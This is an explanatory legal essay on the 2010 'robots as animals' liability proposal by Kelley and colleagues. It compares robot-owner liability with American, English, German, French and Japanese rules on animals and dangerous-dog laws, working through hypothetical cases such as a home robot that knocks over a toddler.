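# Robots as Animals: The 2010 Liability Proposal of Kelley, Schaerer, Gomez and Nicolescu

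## The liability problem and the law on harm done by animals

In 2010 Richard Kelley, Enrique Schaerer, Micaela Gomez and Monica Nicolescu published *Liability in Robotics: An International Perspective on Robots as Animals*, an eleven-page article in the journal *Advanced Robotics*. It covers who should pay when a semi-autonomous robot hurts someone. Such a robot does some things without direct human command, and its owner cannot fully predict its behavior. The article proposes modeling liability for robots on animal owners' liability. Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu had presented a first version at a symposium of the engineering association IEEE in Toyama, Japan, in autumn 2009, according to Nicolescu's publication list at the University of Nevada, Reno. The 2010 article revises that version, and its main distinction is between dangerous robots and safe ones.

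### The problem as it looked in 2009

In March 2009, legal scholar Ryan Calo's *A Short Tour Of Robot Case Law* reviewed American court decisions involving robots, most of which concerned toys, trademarks and celebrity likenesses. In the one about physical injury, a court declined to hold a robot's manufacturer liable for the danger to people at an industrial worksite that nobody had properly secured. That is a fairly easy case for the law, because a factory can fence off its robots and decide who goes near them.

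People expected robots to spread beyond factories. Bill Gates predicted in *Scientific American* in 2007 that robots would follow the path of computers (Bertolini 2013, *Robots as Products*). Some analysts forecast more than $5 billion in annual sales of personal robots by 2015 (Gorlick 2009, *As robots become more common, Stanford experts consider the legal challenges*). Stanford engineers were building a robot called STAIR, an arm with pincers mounted on the lower half of a Segway scooter, which could call an elevator, fetch a stapler from another room or unload a dishwasher. But most robots in homes at the time were Roombas, which are small robotic vacuum cleaners. The legal discussion therefore came well before the accidents and used invented examples, such as a robot that drowns an elderly woman while bathing her.

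Calo had a simpler example that already compares a robot to an animal. A personal robot wanders into a neighbor's yard and collides with a toddler. Is the robot like a dog, so that its owner may have to pay, or do the parents have a claim against the manufacturer? Calo told Gorlick that injured people would sue the manufacturer because it has the money to pay, and that a few high-profile cases could scare engineers and investors away from the field. He wanted the law to shield manufacturers from lawsuits "in appropriate circumstances". But if the manufacturer is shielded, the toddler's parents would have to seek compensation from the owner, who may have done nothing wrong.

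The owner may not even have been able to foresee the harm. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots*, a later discussion, describes a cleaning robot that has a few accidents around the house and learns from them that it can break windows to reach things, though nobody told it or programmed it to do so. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongful injuries, relies heavily on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. In Stanford CIS's *Four Questions*, Calo worries that a robot's unforeseen act could leave "a victim with no perpetrator".

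### What the injured person has to prove

How bad this problem is depends on which kind of claim the toddler's parents bring.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* gives the example of a motorist who looks at a phone instead of the road and causes a fatal crash. The parents would have to show that a reasonable person in the robot owner's position would have acted differently (by shutting the gate, or by taking the robot out of service after it had strayed once before) and that the owner's lapse led to the injury. If the owner shut the gate and followed the manual, the claim fails, however badly the child is hurt.

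Strict liability does not depend on intent or lack of care. If it applied here, the parents would have to prove the injury and that the robot caused it, and the owner's shut gate would be no defense. In common-law systems, where judges have built up much of the law case by case, a strict-liability claim still requires that the defendant could foresee at least the type of harm, as Erdélyi and Erdélyi (2020) explain in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around*. Strict liability also applies only to the categories for which courts or legislatures have adopted it. In American law, these are traditionally intruding livestock, wild animals, animals that are abnormally dangerous for their kind, and abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting.

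Product liability is the liability of manufacturers and sellers for harm caused by a defective product. American law usually classes it as a form of strict liability, since the injured person need not prove carelessness. By the Congressional Research Service's list, the parents would have to prove that

- the defendant sold the robot,
- the defendant was a commercial seller of such products,
- the robot was already defective when the defendant sold it,
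- the child suffered an injury, and
- the defect caused that injury.

Most of the difficulty is in the third item. A defect can be a manufacturing fault, a bad design or an inadequate warning. The test for a design defect may still come close to negligence, because courts compare the product with alternative designs, as Gabison and Xian (2025) note in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. Products can also injure people while working properly. The torts text on Open Casebook uses the case of Thomas Jenner, whose car plowed into a bicycle shop although there was no reason to suspect anything was wrong with the car. This test is hard to apply to a robot that left the factory in good order and learned a bad habit in its owner's house. The parents' lawyer would argue that a design that permits such habits is defective, and might win, but would need expert evidence.

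If the owner took care and nobody can prove a defect, the child's family bears the loss unless some rule of strict liability covers the robot.

### The rules for animals

Courts have long dealt with property that acts in ways its owner neither ordered nor wanted. The standard summary of the American rules is the Restatement (Third) of Torts. It is written by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practicing lawyers, and sets out the common law from court decisions. Courts often follow Restatements, although they are not statutes. The volume with the animal rules is dated 2010, the same year as the robot article. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* reproduces the relevant sections.

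Section 22 makes the owner or possessor of a wild animal strictly liable for physical harm the animal causes. A wild animal must belong to a category that people have not generally domesticated and that is likely to injure someone "unless restrained". Both conditions apply to the category, not the individual animal. Suppose a man checks the lock on his tiger's enclosure every morning, but one afternoon the lock fails and the tiger mauls a neighbor. The neighbor can win without proving that the man was careless with the lock. Evidence that the tiger had been gentle for ten years doesn't help the man either, since tigers as a class are dangerous and undomesticated.

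Strict liability covers only the sort of harm that makes the animal dangerous. Simons (2009) quotes the previous Restatement's example of a bear in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*. Someone who leads a tame bear along a highway must pay anyone the bear bites, whatever precautions they took. But if the bear escapes, falls asleep on the road at night and a careful driver runs into it, the driver has to prove negligence, because a sleeping bear is an obstacle like any other.

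Owners of domestic animals, those that people customarily keep, are by default liable only for negligence. If a dog bites a visitor but had never bitten anyone before or shown any sign that it would, the visitor must prove at common law that the owner controlled it negligently, for instance by letting it roam where it would meet strangers. According to Simons, however, about half of American jurisdictions have statutes that impose strict liability for dog bites even in such cases. In *Rhodes v. MacHugh* (2015), the Washington Court of Appeals quoted the general rule from a state practice manual: for an animal that is not abnormally dangerous for its class, "negligence in controlling the animal must be proven".

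If the same dog bites a second visitor a month later, Section 23 applies. The owner or possessor is strictly liable if the dog has a dangerous tendency that is abnormal for its category, the owner or possessor knows or has "reason to know" of that tendency, and the harm results from it. Simons explains "reason to know" as knowledge available from facts the owner already has. Lawyers call the knowledge requirement the scienter rule, from the Latin for "knowingly". When these conditions are met, the owner is liable even if the dog's muzzle slipped off through nobody's fault. But if the dog injures a cyclist by lying on a dark path, the harm doesn't result from its known tendency to bite, so the cyclist must prove negligence.

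Whether an animal is abnormally dangerous depends heavily on the class with which a court compares it. Bulls are more dangerous than cows, so a bull might seem abnormal for cattle. The older Restatement nonetheless kept ordinary bulls and stallions out of strict liability because their temper is a customary part of farming. The current Restatement suggests, in a comment with which the Washington Court of Appeals begins its opinion, that courts might in future consider whether particular genders of a species are unusually dangerous for that species. Anyone who wants to extend section 23 to a new kind of thing must first choose a comparison class, because a court can't decide what is abnormal without knowing what is normal.

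Two further provisions limit strict liability. A person who comes close to the animal to get some benefit from it loses the strict-liability claim and must prove negligence. Someone who lives near a zoo and is injured by its escaped tiger can therefore rely on strict liability, but a paying visitor cannot, and neither can a vet or groomer who takes in a dangerous dog. Under section 25, an injured person who was careless recovers less, in proportion to their share of the responsibility.

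The current Restatement also names both the owner and the possessor of a wild animal, while the earlier one named only the possessor. The Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a chapter of model jury instructions, likewise uses the phrase "owner or keeper". The two can be different people, as when a friend looks after a dog for a week, and the victim may then be able to choose which of them to sue.

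The animal has no legal standing. Nobody sues the tiger, which has no duties and no money. The law holds a person or a company, such as a zoo, liable because of their relation to the animal, and it need not consider what the animal intended or whether it deserves blame. Robots are in the same position under current law. According to *Beyond Asimov*, an article on responsibility in robotics, a robot is legally a product and liability falls on its owner or manufacturer. A lawyer who applies the animal rules to robots can therefore say who pays for the toddler's injury without deciding whether a robot could ever be a legal person.

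### Why tigers and dogs get different rules

The drafters of the current Restatement gave several reasons for strict liability. Simons examines them in detail, working from a 2005 draft, and finds most of them sound.

The strongest reason for strict liability is unusual risk. Few people keep tigers, and those who do impose a danger on neighbors who impose nothing comparable in return. Dogs and cats are common, so neighbors largely impose the modest risks of ordinary pets on each other. A dog with a known tendency to bite poses a greater risk than other people's dogs do, which is why its owner is strictly liable. The tiger's owner also gets all the pleasure of keeping it, so it seems fair that the owner should pay for the injuries it causes.

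Another reason has to do with the choice to keep the animal at all. A negligence trial is good at asking whether the lock was adequate. It is bad at asking whether a person should own a tiger in a suburb in the first place, and courts mostly avoid that question. Under strict liability they don't need to ask it. An owner who expects to pay for every mauling has a reason to weigh the cost and perhaps give the tiger up. (The drafters themselves were cool toward this argument in the form that the judge Richard Posner gave it, and called it oversimplified.)

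Control is a less direct justification for liability. The drafters argued that in some accidents the defendant's activity is almost the only cause of the harm. Simons rejects this because an accident always requires a victim who is there to be hurt, but he accepts the narrower point that whoever plays the dominant role is usually best placed to reduce the risk. His example is blasting, but the point applies reasonably well to a tiger, because the owner chooses the enclosure and a passer-by can do very little. This justifies putting the cost on the owner but doesn't imply that the owner could have prevented the particular attack.

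Product liability rests partly on the idea that a manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries over all its customers through its prices. The drafters refused to apply that idea to animals and dangerous activities, and Simons agrees with them, because someone injured by a tiger has normally bought nothing from its owner. Owner liability and manufacturer liability therefore have partly different justifications, even where both are strict.

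Simons's main complaint is that these reasons also apply to dogs that have never bitten. The owner of such a dog gets a private benefit and exposes neighbors who own no dog to a risk they don't impose in return, and everyone knows that any dog might bite. He concludes that the scienter rule is arbitrary, and the number of dog-bite statutes suggests that many legislatures weren't persuaded by it either. Ordinary dog owners seem to escape strict liability because dogs are common and people are used to them. The Restatement's drafters say nearly the same about activities in general, observing that once an activity becomes normal, worries about whether anyone should engage in it tend to fade. Cars, for example, injure far more people than tigers do, but drivers are liable only for negligence.

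## How the proposal classifies robots and assigns liability

In 2009 Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed that the owner of a semi-autonomous machine should be "liable for the negligent supervision of that machine", much as the owner of a domesticated animal is liable for supervising it negligently. In *Are robots like animals?* (2019), the legal scholar John Danaher quotes this rule from page 75 of their conference paper and describes the three as the foremost proponents of the approach. The full texts of the 2009 paper and the 2010 article were not available, so this account relies on later works that quote, summarize or cite them.

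Because the 2009 rule is a negligence rule, an owner who shut the gate and followed the manual would still owe nothing. The rule adds a duty to supervise, which puts a robot owner in the same position as a dog owner. If a toaster did something strange, its owner could reasonably say they had no reason to be watching it, but a dog owner can't say that, because everyone knows that dogs wander and do things nobody told them to do. A robot owner likewise can't be excused because the robot acted by itself, since its ability to do so is the reason the owner has to supervise it.

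Duffy and Hopkins (2013), in *Sit, Stay, Drive*, also compare autonomous machines with dogs, but conclude that owners of autonomous cars should be strictly liable. Dog law supports both conclusions because it requires proof of negligence in some cases and imposes strict liability in others. A proposal to treat robots like dogs therefore needs to specify which rule applies.

### The argument from animals to robots

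Danaher illustrates the reasoning with a horse. Its owner is leading it through a village when it breaks loose and runs through the farmers' market, causing a lot of damage. Even the best trainer can't control a horse at every moment, but the common view is still that the owner is responsible, either strictly or for negligence. Supporters of the analogy think the same should hold for a robot that even the best programmer can't fully predict. Written out, the argument is:

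1. Some robots act partly on their own, so neither their owners nor their programmers can fully predict them.
2. The law already deals with property that behaves like this, because animals do, and it makes their owners answer for harm.
3. Robots resemble animals in the respects that justify this treatment.
4. The law should therefore make robot owners answer in a similar way.

Some robots act partly on their own, such as the cleaning robot that learned to break windows, but a machine that repeats a fixed sequence of movements does not. The law holds owners liable for harm their animals cause, but it treats tigers and dogs differently, so "a similar way" could mean either strict liability or negligence.

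The analogy between robots and animals needs more support. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, lists several similarities between animals and AI systems. Both behave erratically, live alongside people and can't fully communicate with them. People also grow attached to both, and companies build some robots, such as Boston Dynamics' robot dog SpotMini and the robotic baby seal Paro, to look like animals. Some of these similarities have little to do with who should pay for an injury; a robot's animal-like appearance, for example, doesn't make it safer.

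The animal analogy holds to the extent that the reasons for holding animal owners liable also apply to robot owners. An animal's owner chose to keep it, benefits from it and can do more than a passer-by to prevent an attack. A robot's owner also chose to keep the robot and benefits from it, but the analogy is weaker on control. The owner can lock a door or switch the robot off, but the manufacturer designed the robot and may still be able to change its software, which is one reason some critics reject the analogy. The resemblance is therefore a decent argument for giving owners a duty, but not for excusing manufacturers.

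Danaher suggests that the value of the analogy depends on whom one is arguing with. It helps against someone who thinks a robot's autonomy frees the people behind it from liability, because the law already holds people liable for animals that act on their own. This modest use of the analogy doesn't require robots to be like animals in any deeper way.

### Dangerous robots and safe robots

A rule based only on domesticated animals treats all semi-autonomous robots alike, even though they differ enormously in the harm they can do. Calo's survey of robot cases includes a police robot with a mounted gun and a claw for breaking glass. Few people would want the owner of an autonomous version of it to have the same obligations as the owner of a robotic vacuum cleaner.

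In their 2010 article, Kelley and colleagues treated the distinction between dangerous and safe robots as the important one. They suggested, by analogy with dangerous dogs, that it might be appropriate to ban or restrict dangerous robots. They also kept the comparison with pets, for which Lior cites the article's second page. But the later works do not report a test for telling the two classes apart, a standard of liability for dangerous robots or a separate rule for manufacturers. On those points, one can only work out what the rules for animals would imply.

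Lior explains why the most obvious alternative, the law's own distinction between wild and domestic animals, is difficult to apply to robots. People can recognize a domesticated animal by its history of taming or its lifelong obedience, but AI systems offer no comparable signs. In another sense, all AI systems are domesticated, since a programmer built and trained each one for some task, so a test based on domestication would put every robot in the same class. The legal definition of a wild animal also requires that animals of its kind be likely to injure someone unless restrained. This requirement can apply to robots, and it is roughly what "dangerous" means. That is a good reason to prefer the 2010 distinction, whether or not it was the original reason for adopting it.

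The distinction between dangerous and safe robots only approximately matches the one between wild and domestic animals, because the dangerous dog in the paper's analogy is a domestic animal. A dog may be considered dangerous because of its own record, such as having bitten a visitor, or because it belongs to a type that the law treats as dangerous whatever the individual has done, as some countries' dog laws do. Applied to robots, the first meaning would single out one machine that had already hurt someone. The second would cover a whole model, including units that had never been used, much as the rule for tigers covers all tigers.

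A ban is meant to prevent injuries by keeping the machine away from people, whereas liability determines who pays after an injury. Restrictions fall between the two. The law might require a muzzle or leash for a dog, and a speed limit, a fenced area or a trained operator for a robot. Bans and restrictions suit cases where money is a poor remedy, such as when a machine can kill, or where the owner couldn't afford to pay. But banning a model takes it away from careful owners as well as careless ones.

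Any such rule needs a way to tell which robots are dangerous. Lior thinks autonomous weapons are easy to classify because they are inherently more able to cause damage, but points out that a system with an innocent purpose can still be highly unpredictable. An unpredictable robot isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A small robotic vacuum cleaner may take an unpredictable route through the living room and at worst bump into someone's ankle, while a heavy machine may crush a person in its way by doing exactly what its program prescribes. If the classes are supposed to track the risk to other people, they should depend more on the likely severity and frequency of injuries than on how surprising the robot's behavior is. Unpredictability matters mainly because it makes injuries harder to avoid.

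### What owners and manufacturers would owe

For the owner of a safe robot, the animal rules lead back to the 2009 proposal, which is liability for negligent supervision.

If dangerous robots are like wild animals, their owners would be strictly liable for the harm they cause. Under Lior's application of this rule, the keeper or custodian of an AI system, usually its owner, is liable regardless of negligence if people know that the system is as dangerous as a wild animal and likely to do harm if it escapes. Kelley and colleagues suggested bans, but that does not mean they proposed strict liability. A legislature can restrict a machine and still require an injured person to prove negligence, or it can allow the machine without restriction and make its owner pay for every injury.

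The classification can decide the first victim's case. Before anyone has been hurt, the owner of a safe robot usually has no reason to know of any danger and is liable only for negligence, whereas the owner of a dangerous robot would be strictly liable from the start. Lior doubts that the two classes make much difference, because once the owner of a seemingly harmless system learns that it is dangerous, the rule on known dangerous tendencies makes that owner strictly liable too. This is right about the second accident, when the owner already knows of the danger.

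Animal law is less useful for deciding manufacturers' liability. Its rules apply to owners and possessors, and the closest thing to a manufacturer is a breeder, who has far less control over how a dog turns out. The manufacturer's liability therefore has to come from product liability law, which a new rule for owners would leave in place. In *Liability issues with Artificial Intelligence in the national and international context*, a master's thesis that cites both papers, Rautanen (2020) allows that manufacturers could often be strictly liable and that owners could be liable in the way that animal owners are.

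An injured person who can prove a defect should use that claim, Lior advises, but the proof is hard for each kind of defect:

- Manufacturing faults are less likely in software, and most harmful systems work as their makers built them.
- For a design defect, the injured person has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which is difficult if nobody can explain how a self-taught system reached its decision.
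- The duty to warn covers only risks that the manufacturer could reasonably know of at the time of sale, and a long list of warnings in the box may satisfy it cheaply.

The last problem gets worse if users can modify the robot, since the manufacturer can't foresee every change they will make. These difficulties make the owner's liability more important in practice, because a claim against the owner may be the only one the injured person can prove.

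### The toddler in the neighbor's yard

Calo's example of a home robot that wanders next door and collides with a toddler comes out differently in the two classes.

If the robot is a light machine that carries laundry and counts as safe, the parents bear the loss unless they can prove negligent supervision or a defect.

Suppose the robot gets out again a month later and hits another child. The owner now knows that it strays, so under the rule on known dangerous tendencies the owner is strictly liable if straying is abnormal for robots of its kind. This condition is easier to apply to dogs than to robots of the same model, because dogs differ from one another and the robots may all run the same software. If only this robot strays, the owner is strictly liable. If every robot of the model strays, then straying is normal for the model, and the parents have to prove that the owner was negligent.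 But the same evidence would help them against the manufacturer, since a whole model that strays looks badly designed. So the choice of which robots to compare it with affects whether the owner or the manufacturer is easier to sue.

If the robot is instead a heavy machine with a cutting blade, it might well count as dangerous. Under the wild-animal rule, the parents would then only have to prove that it belongs to the dangerous class and that the trait that makes it dangerous caused the child's injury. If that trait is the blade, strict liability would not apply when the child trips over the machine while it is switched off on the lawn. The parents would have to prove negligence, as in the case of the sleeping bear on the road. This would be easier if the law required owners to keep such machines inside a fence, because an owner who left one outside the fence would find it hard to claim reasonable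 care.

Something close to Calo's example happened in 2016, when a security robot in a shopping mall knocked down a toddler. Huberman (2020) mentions the incident in a footnote in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. The owner and the keeper of such a robot can easily be different companies, for example if a mall rents its robots from a security firm. A rule that binds only the owner would then not cover the company that decides where the robot patrols and how crowded the place is when it does. Animal law in many places avoids this problem by making the possessor or keeper liable as well.

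### Two tests of the classes

Neither of the following cases comes from Kelley and colleagues. They are tests of how well the distinction between dangerous and safe robots works.

Suppose a hobbyist buys a secondhand industrial arm that spent ten years behind a fence in a car factory, and bolts it to the kitchen floor. The arm is the same as before, but now there is no fence, and there are children in the house. Whether the arm was already dangerous in the factory or became dangerous when it moved depends on whether "dangerous" describes the machine alone or the machine in its surroundings. The phrase "unless restrained" in the definition of a wild animal supports the first reading, under which the arm was always dangerous and the fence merely contained it. That reading also gives a sensible result, since the hobbyist would be strictly liable if the arm injured a visiting child, however carefully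 they had installed it.

A claim against the arm's manufacturer would be weaker. If the manufacturer built the arm for use behind a fence, it could cite *Payne v. ABB Flexible Automation* (1997), the case in Calo's survey about an unsecured worksite, and argue that an unfenced kitchen is no different.

If the arm only repeats a fixed program, it is hardly semi-autonomous, so the robots-as-animals framework may not apply to it, even though it is far more dangerous than most machines the framework covers. A law concerned mainly with danger would have to cover the arm anyway. The comparison with animals would then add little, and the older rule on abnormally dangerous activities may fit better.

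The other test case is a home robot classed as safe that receives a software update overnight. The update makes it move faster and brake later, and the next morning it knocks a child over. The owner had no reason to know that anything had changed. If the robot is still in the safe class, the owner owes nothing.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) runs into the same problem with AI agents, software systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It considers adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, so that a court would ask who the agent's keeper is and whether the agent belongs to a "dangerous species", in which case liability would be strict. It then concedes that an agent may never have behaved dangerously before, so its user wouldn't know of the danger and wouldn't be liable. This conflates the rules for safe and dangerous kinds of animal. The owner's knowledge matters only when an individual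 of a safe kind turns out to be dangerous, whereas a tiger's owner is liable even for its first attack. The concession therefore applies to the updated robot only if the update left it in the safe class.

An update may reach every robot of a model within hours, whereas no breed of dog changes its temper overnight. This makes it hard to say whether a robot that an update has made dangerous is abnormally dangerous. The updated robots are abnormal compared with last week's but normal compared with each other. A regulator could move the whole model into the dangerous class, but probably only after some injuries, too late to help the first victims. A warning from the manufacturer would work faster. An owner who reads that the update has caused collisions and leaves the robot running has reason to know of the danger, and can no longer rely on the robot's good record.

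For the first injury, the manufacturer is the more natural defendant, since it wrote the update and could have tested it. But the usual product-liability claim requires a defect that existed when the defendant sold the robot, and this robot had none then. The parents might have to argue that the manufacturer released the update negligently. They could also argue that a company able to change a robot's behavior in someone else's house is still partly in charge of it, and so should count as one of its keepers.

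## The comparison across jurisdictions

Kelley and colleagues called their 2010 article an international perspective. The later works that describe it cover its two classes of robots, but not which countries Kelley and colleagues compare or what they conclude from the comparison. Everything below therefore comes from the law and from lawyers who explain it, not from their article.

The proposal depends on existing animal law. The 2009 version assumed that the owner of a domesticated animal is liable for supervising it negligently. That is roughly the rule in American common law, but in Germany and France the owner of a pet dog can be liable without negligence. Erdélyi and Erdélyi observe that most legal systems separate negligence from strict liability and recognize strict liability to very different degrees, yet tend to reach similar solutions. The rules on animals in England, Germany, France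 and Japan only partly support this observation.

### Four rules for the same dog

In England, the Animals Act 1971 replaced the common-law rules on strict liability for animals. Under section 2(1), the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species is liable for any damage it causes. For other animals, section 2(2) imposes strict liability only if the damage came from certain characteristics of the animal that the keeper knew about. Section 6 defines a keeper as anyone who owns or possesses the animal, and adds the head of the household if the owner or possessor is under sixteen. Other claims remain available. A textbook chapter from Oxford University Press mentions battery, which applies to an owner who sets a dog on someone. A battery claim would also work against a person who ordered a robot to attack, without any analogy to animals.

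Section 833 of the *German Civil Code* makes keepers strictly liable for damage their animals cause, with an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation, business or subsistence. The keeper of such an animal escapes liability by proving reasonable care in supervising it, or by proving that the damage would have happened anyway. The keeper of a pet has no such defense, according to a French law course from UNJF that compares the two countries. A dairy farmer whose cow breaks through a sound fence therefore has a defense, but a family whose pet pony does the same does not. *Rewilding in Germany*, Lifescape Project's guide for people who release animals into the wild, states that the injured person does not have to prove fault in either case.

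Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes no exception for working animals. The owner of an animal, or the person using it at the time, is liable for the damage it causes, even if it had strayed or escaped. At festivals where bulls run through the streets, the bulls' breeders and the organizers can be liable without negligence, and French courts no longer let them argue that the injured person had accepted the risk. The sponsors of a bill on these festivals in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, feared that this would end many local events. In England, section 5 of the Animals Act keeps the defense that the injured person accepted the risk.

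Japan is the most lenient of the three countries with a civil code. Article 718 of its code makes the possessor liable, along with anyone who manages the animal on the possessor's behalf. But the possessor is not liable if they prove they managed the animal with reasonable care for its kind and nature, as Ono explains in *民法 718 条の立法過程と判例*, a study of the article's drafting and case law. This is close to negligence, except that the possessor has to prove care instead of the victim having to prove carelessness.

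| Law | Who is liable | For which animals | Does proof of care help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England: Animals Act 1971, sections 2 and 6 | Any keeper (owner or possessor) | Dangerous species always; others only for certain known characteristics | No, where strict liability applies; otherwise the victim must prove negligence |
| Germany: Civil Code, section 833 | The keeper | All | Only for working domestic animals |
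| France: Civil Code, article 1243 | The owner, or the user during use | All | No |
| Japan: Civil Code, article 718 | The possessor, and whoever manages the animal for them | All | Yes |

The distinction between wild and domestic animals, which matters so much in American law, appears in neither the French nor the Japanese article. In Roman law, it originally helped to settle who owned an animal, as Giménez-Candela (2025) explains in *Legal Classifications of Animals*. A hunter came to own a wild animal by capturing it, and if it escaped, it belonged to nobody again. If liability followed ownership in this way, a bear's owner would stop being liable as soon as the bear escaped. Modern statutes avoid that result. The French article expressly covers escaped animals, and under the English act the last keeper remains the keeper until somebody else becomes one. In both countries, an owner would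 therefore remain responsible for a robot that wandered off.

### Whether a robot could belong to a "dangerous species"

Of the four laws, the English act comes closest to the distinction between dangerous and safe robots. Its definition of a dangerous species joins two tests, and a species has to meet both. It must not be "commonly domesticated in the British Islands". Its fully grown animals must also normally be likely to cause severe damage unless restrained, or be such that any damage they do cause is likely to be severe. The typical claim, according to Exchange Chambers' *Claims under the Animals Act 1971 and how to defeat them*, comes from a zoo visitor injured by an escaped lion. (The American rules would make a paying visitor prove negligence, so even two common-law countries disagree about the lion.)

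The domestication test depends on the country as well as the animal. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a trained circus elephant, which knocked down a booth and injured a performer inside. The elephant came from Burma, where elephants had long worked alongside people. The court still held the circus strictly liable, because English law treated all elephants as dangerous, regardless of the individual animal's temperament. Exchange Chambers describes the case as an influence on how lawyers approach the act.

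It is hard to say what domestication would mean for a robot. If building and training a robot for a task domesticates it, as Lior suggests, no robot could belong to a dangerous species, even if it killed many people. If domestication means a biological process that takes many generations, no robot has gone through it, and the danger test would decide every case. If it means being common in British homes, a robotic vacuum cleaner would count as domesticated and a new kind of humanoid robot would not. But strict liability could stop applying to the humanoid once it sold well, and neighbors who don't own one would lose that protection. The biological reading gives the most sensible results, and it leaves English law with roughly the distinction that Kelley and colleagues proposed.

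The danger test carries over to robots better. It covers a machine that rarely hurts anyone but is likely to do severe damage when it does, so a heavy lifting robot with a low accident rate could still count as dangerous. The words "fully grown" also help with robots that learn. A lion cub belongs to a dangerous species because of what lions grow into. By the same reasoning, a court could judge a learning robot by how its model normally behaves after a year in use, rather than on its first day.

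"Unless restrained" is harder to apply. Suppose a robot has powerful motors and a software limit that keeps it to walking pace. If the limit is a restraint, like a cage, the court has to imagine the robot without it, and many mild-looking machines would count as dangerous. If the limit is part of the robot's character, like a breed's docility, the robot is safe while the limit stays in place. The comparison with a cage seems to fit better where an owner can switch the limit off than where removing it would mean rebuilding the machine.

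Robots outside the dangerous class would fall under section 2(2), which English judges have criticised. Deka Chambers (2021), in a briefing on dogs and horses, quotes one judge who called it "oracular and opaque" and another who called its drafting "grotesque". Most of the trouble comes from the characteristic it requires the animal to have. This can be one that is abnormal for the species, as in America, or one that animals of the species normally show only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".

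The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied those words in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something frightened a group of horses, which broke out of a properly fenced field and ran onto a main road, where one of them collided with a car. Although bolting is normal for a terrified horse, the judges held the keepers strictly liable by three votes to two, because horses bolt like this only in particular circumstances and the keepers knew that they do.

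The American and English rules could give different results for a robot whose fault is common to its whole model. For example, every unit might swerve when low sunlight blinds its camera. Under the American rule on abnormal tendencies, the swerving is normal for the model, so the victim has to prove negligence. Under the English rule, an owner who knows about the swerving could be strictly liable even though every unit does it, if the injury is of a kind that swerving makes likely or that is likely to be severe.

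### Banning a type of dog

Kelley and colleagues suggested that the law might ban or restrict dangerous robots as it does dangerous dogs. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 is such a law. Unlike the Animals Act, section 1 makes it a crime to breed, sell or give away dogs of particular types, originally the pit bull terrier and the Japanese tosa. Keeping one is also a crime unless the owner has an exemption, which comes with conditions such as neutering the dog, insuring it against injuries to other people, and using a muzzle and lead in public. Ministers can add types, as they did with the XL Bully in 2023.

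Under the Dangerous Dogs Act, an owner who keeps a pit bull without an exemption commits a crime, even if the dog is gentle, has never bitten anyone and is carefully looked after. The Animals Act, by contrast, applies only once an animal has caused damage. The Dangerous Dogs Act also has a rule based on behavior. Under section 3, the owner or person in charge of a dog of any breed commits an offense if the dog is dangerously out of control.

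The two acts use "dangerous" in different senses. One restricts the keeping of pit bulls because they are considered dangerous, but under the Animals Act they don't belong to a dangerous species, because dogs are commonly domesticated in Britain. Liability for a bite is therefore not automatic. Someone bitten by an illegal pit bull must rely on section 2(2) or prove negligence, just like someone bitten by a spaniel.

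French law also separates the classification of dogs as dangerous from liability for the harm they do. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, a minister noted that the holder of a dog outside the legal category of dangerous dogs still has a duty to be careful and is still subject to the ordinary rule on liability. If a regulator certified a robot as safe, its French owner would presumably still have to pay for any harm it did.

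A ban by type might be easier to apply to robots than to dogs, because robots have model numbers. British courts have to decide from a dog's physical features whether it is of the pit bull type, and the act presumes that it is unless the owner proves otherwise. But two robots of the same model may run different software, so a ban by model could cover harmless machines and miss dangerous ones. The exemption scheme is probably the better part of the act to copy. A law could allow a powerful robot on condition that its owner registers it, insures it and keeps it fenced in. The insurance would then compensate anyone the robot injured, which a ban alone would not do.

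### The toddler in four countries

Suppose a lightweight laundry robot gets into a neighbor's yard and knocks over a toddler. The robot has never strayed before, its owner had shut the gate, and the court applies the rules on liability for animals.

In England, the parents would have to prove negligence, because the owner knew of no relevant characteristic, and they would probably lose. In Japan, the owner would have to prove care appropriate to that kind of robot. The shut gate would help, but if nobody can explain how the robot got out, the doubt counts against the owner.

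French courts can hold a robot's owner liable without comparing the robot to an animal. Article 1242 of the Civil Code already makes people liable for damage done by things in their custody, which includes robots, and UNJF notes that this liability is technically no different from liability for animals. The analogy could at most help to settle who has custody of the robot.

Under the German rule, liability depends on what the robot is for. If a family keeps it for convenience, it resembles a pet and the family is liable. If a laundry business uses the same robot, the business can defend itself by proving that it took care. Whether the robot is dangerous or safe doesn't affect this result, so a business, which may well run heavier machines than a household, would still have the easier defense. A household robot also fits the German categories badly because it does useful work, as a farm horse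 does, but doesn't earn its keeper a living.

If a shopping mall rents a security robot, the four laws also lead to different defendants. In England, the victim could sue both the rental company as owner and the mall as possessor. The French article makes the owner or the user liable, so the two companies would argue over which was using the robot. In Japan, the mall would probably be liable as possessor, and so might a contractor that ran the robot for it. German law makes the keeper liable, and section 834 adds anyone who has contracted to supervise the animal but gives that person a defense of reasonable care.

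All four laws place liability on a person connected with the animal, and none excuses that person merely because the animal acted on its own. If robots were treated like animals, an owner who knew that a robot was dangerous and did nothing about it would probably be liable in all four countries. The countries would differ over a first accident with a careful owner, which is the case that made robots seem like a legal problem. The 2009 rule of negligent supervision fits English law and, with the burden of proof reversed, Japanese law. In France, and for household robots in Germany, adopting it would give victims less protection than they have against the owner of a dog.

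## How later writers used and disputed the analogy

More of the works that cite the 2010 article criticize its proposal than follow it. The computer ethicist Deborah Johnson and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio cite both the article and the 2009 conference paper, and reject the comparison with animals. Lior also cites both but prefers the law on agents. Rautanen comes closest to accepting the proposal, but would also make manufacturers strictly liable in many cases. Danaher defends the analogy in *Are robots like animals?* but discusses only the 2009 version, so the defense does not use the distinction between dangerous and safe robots.

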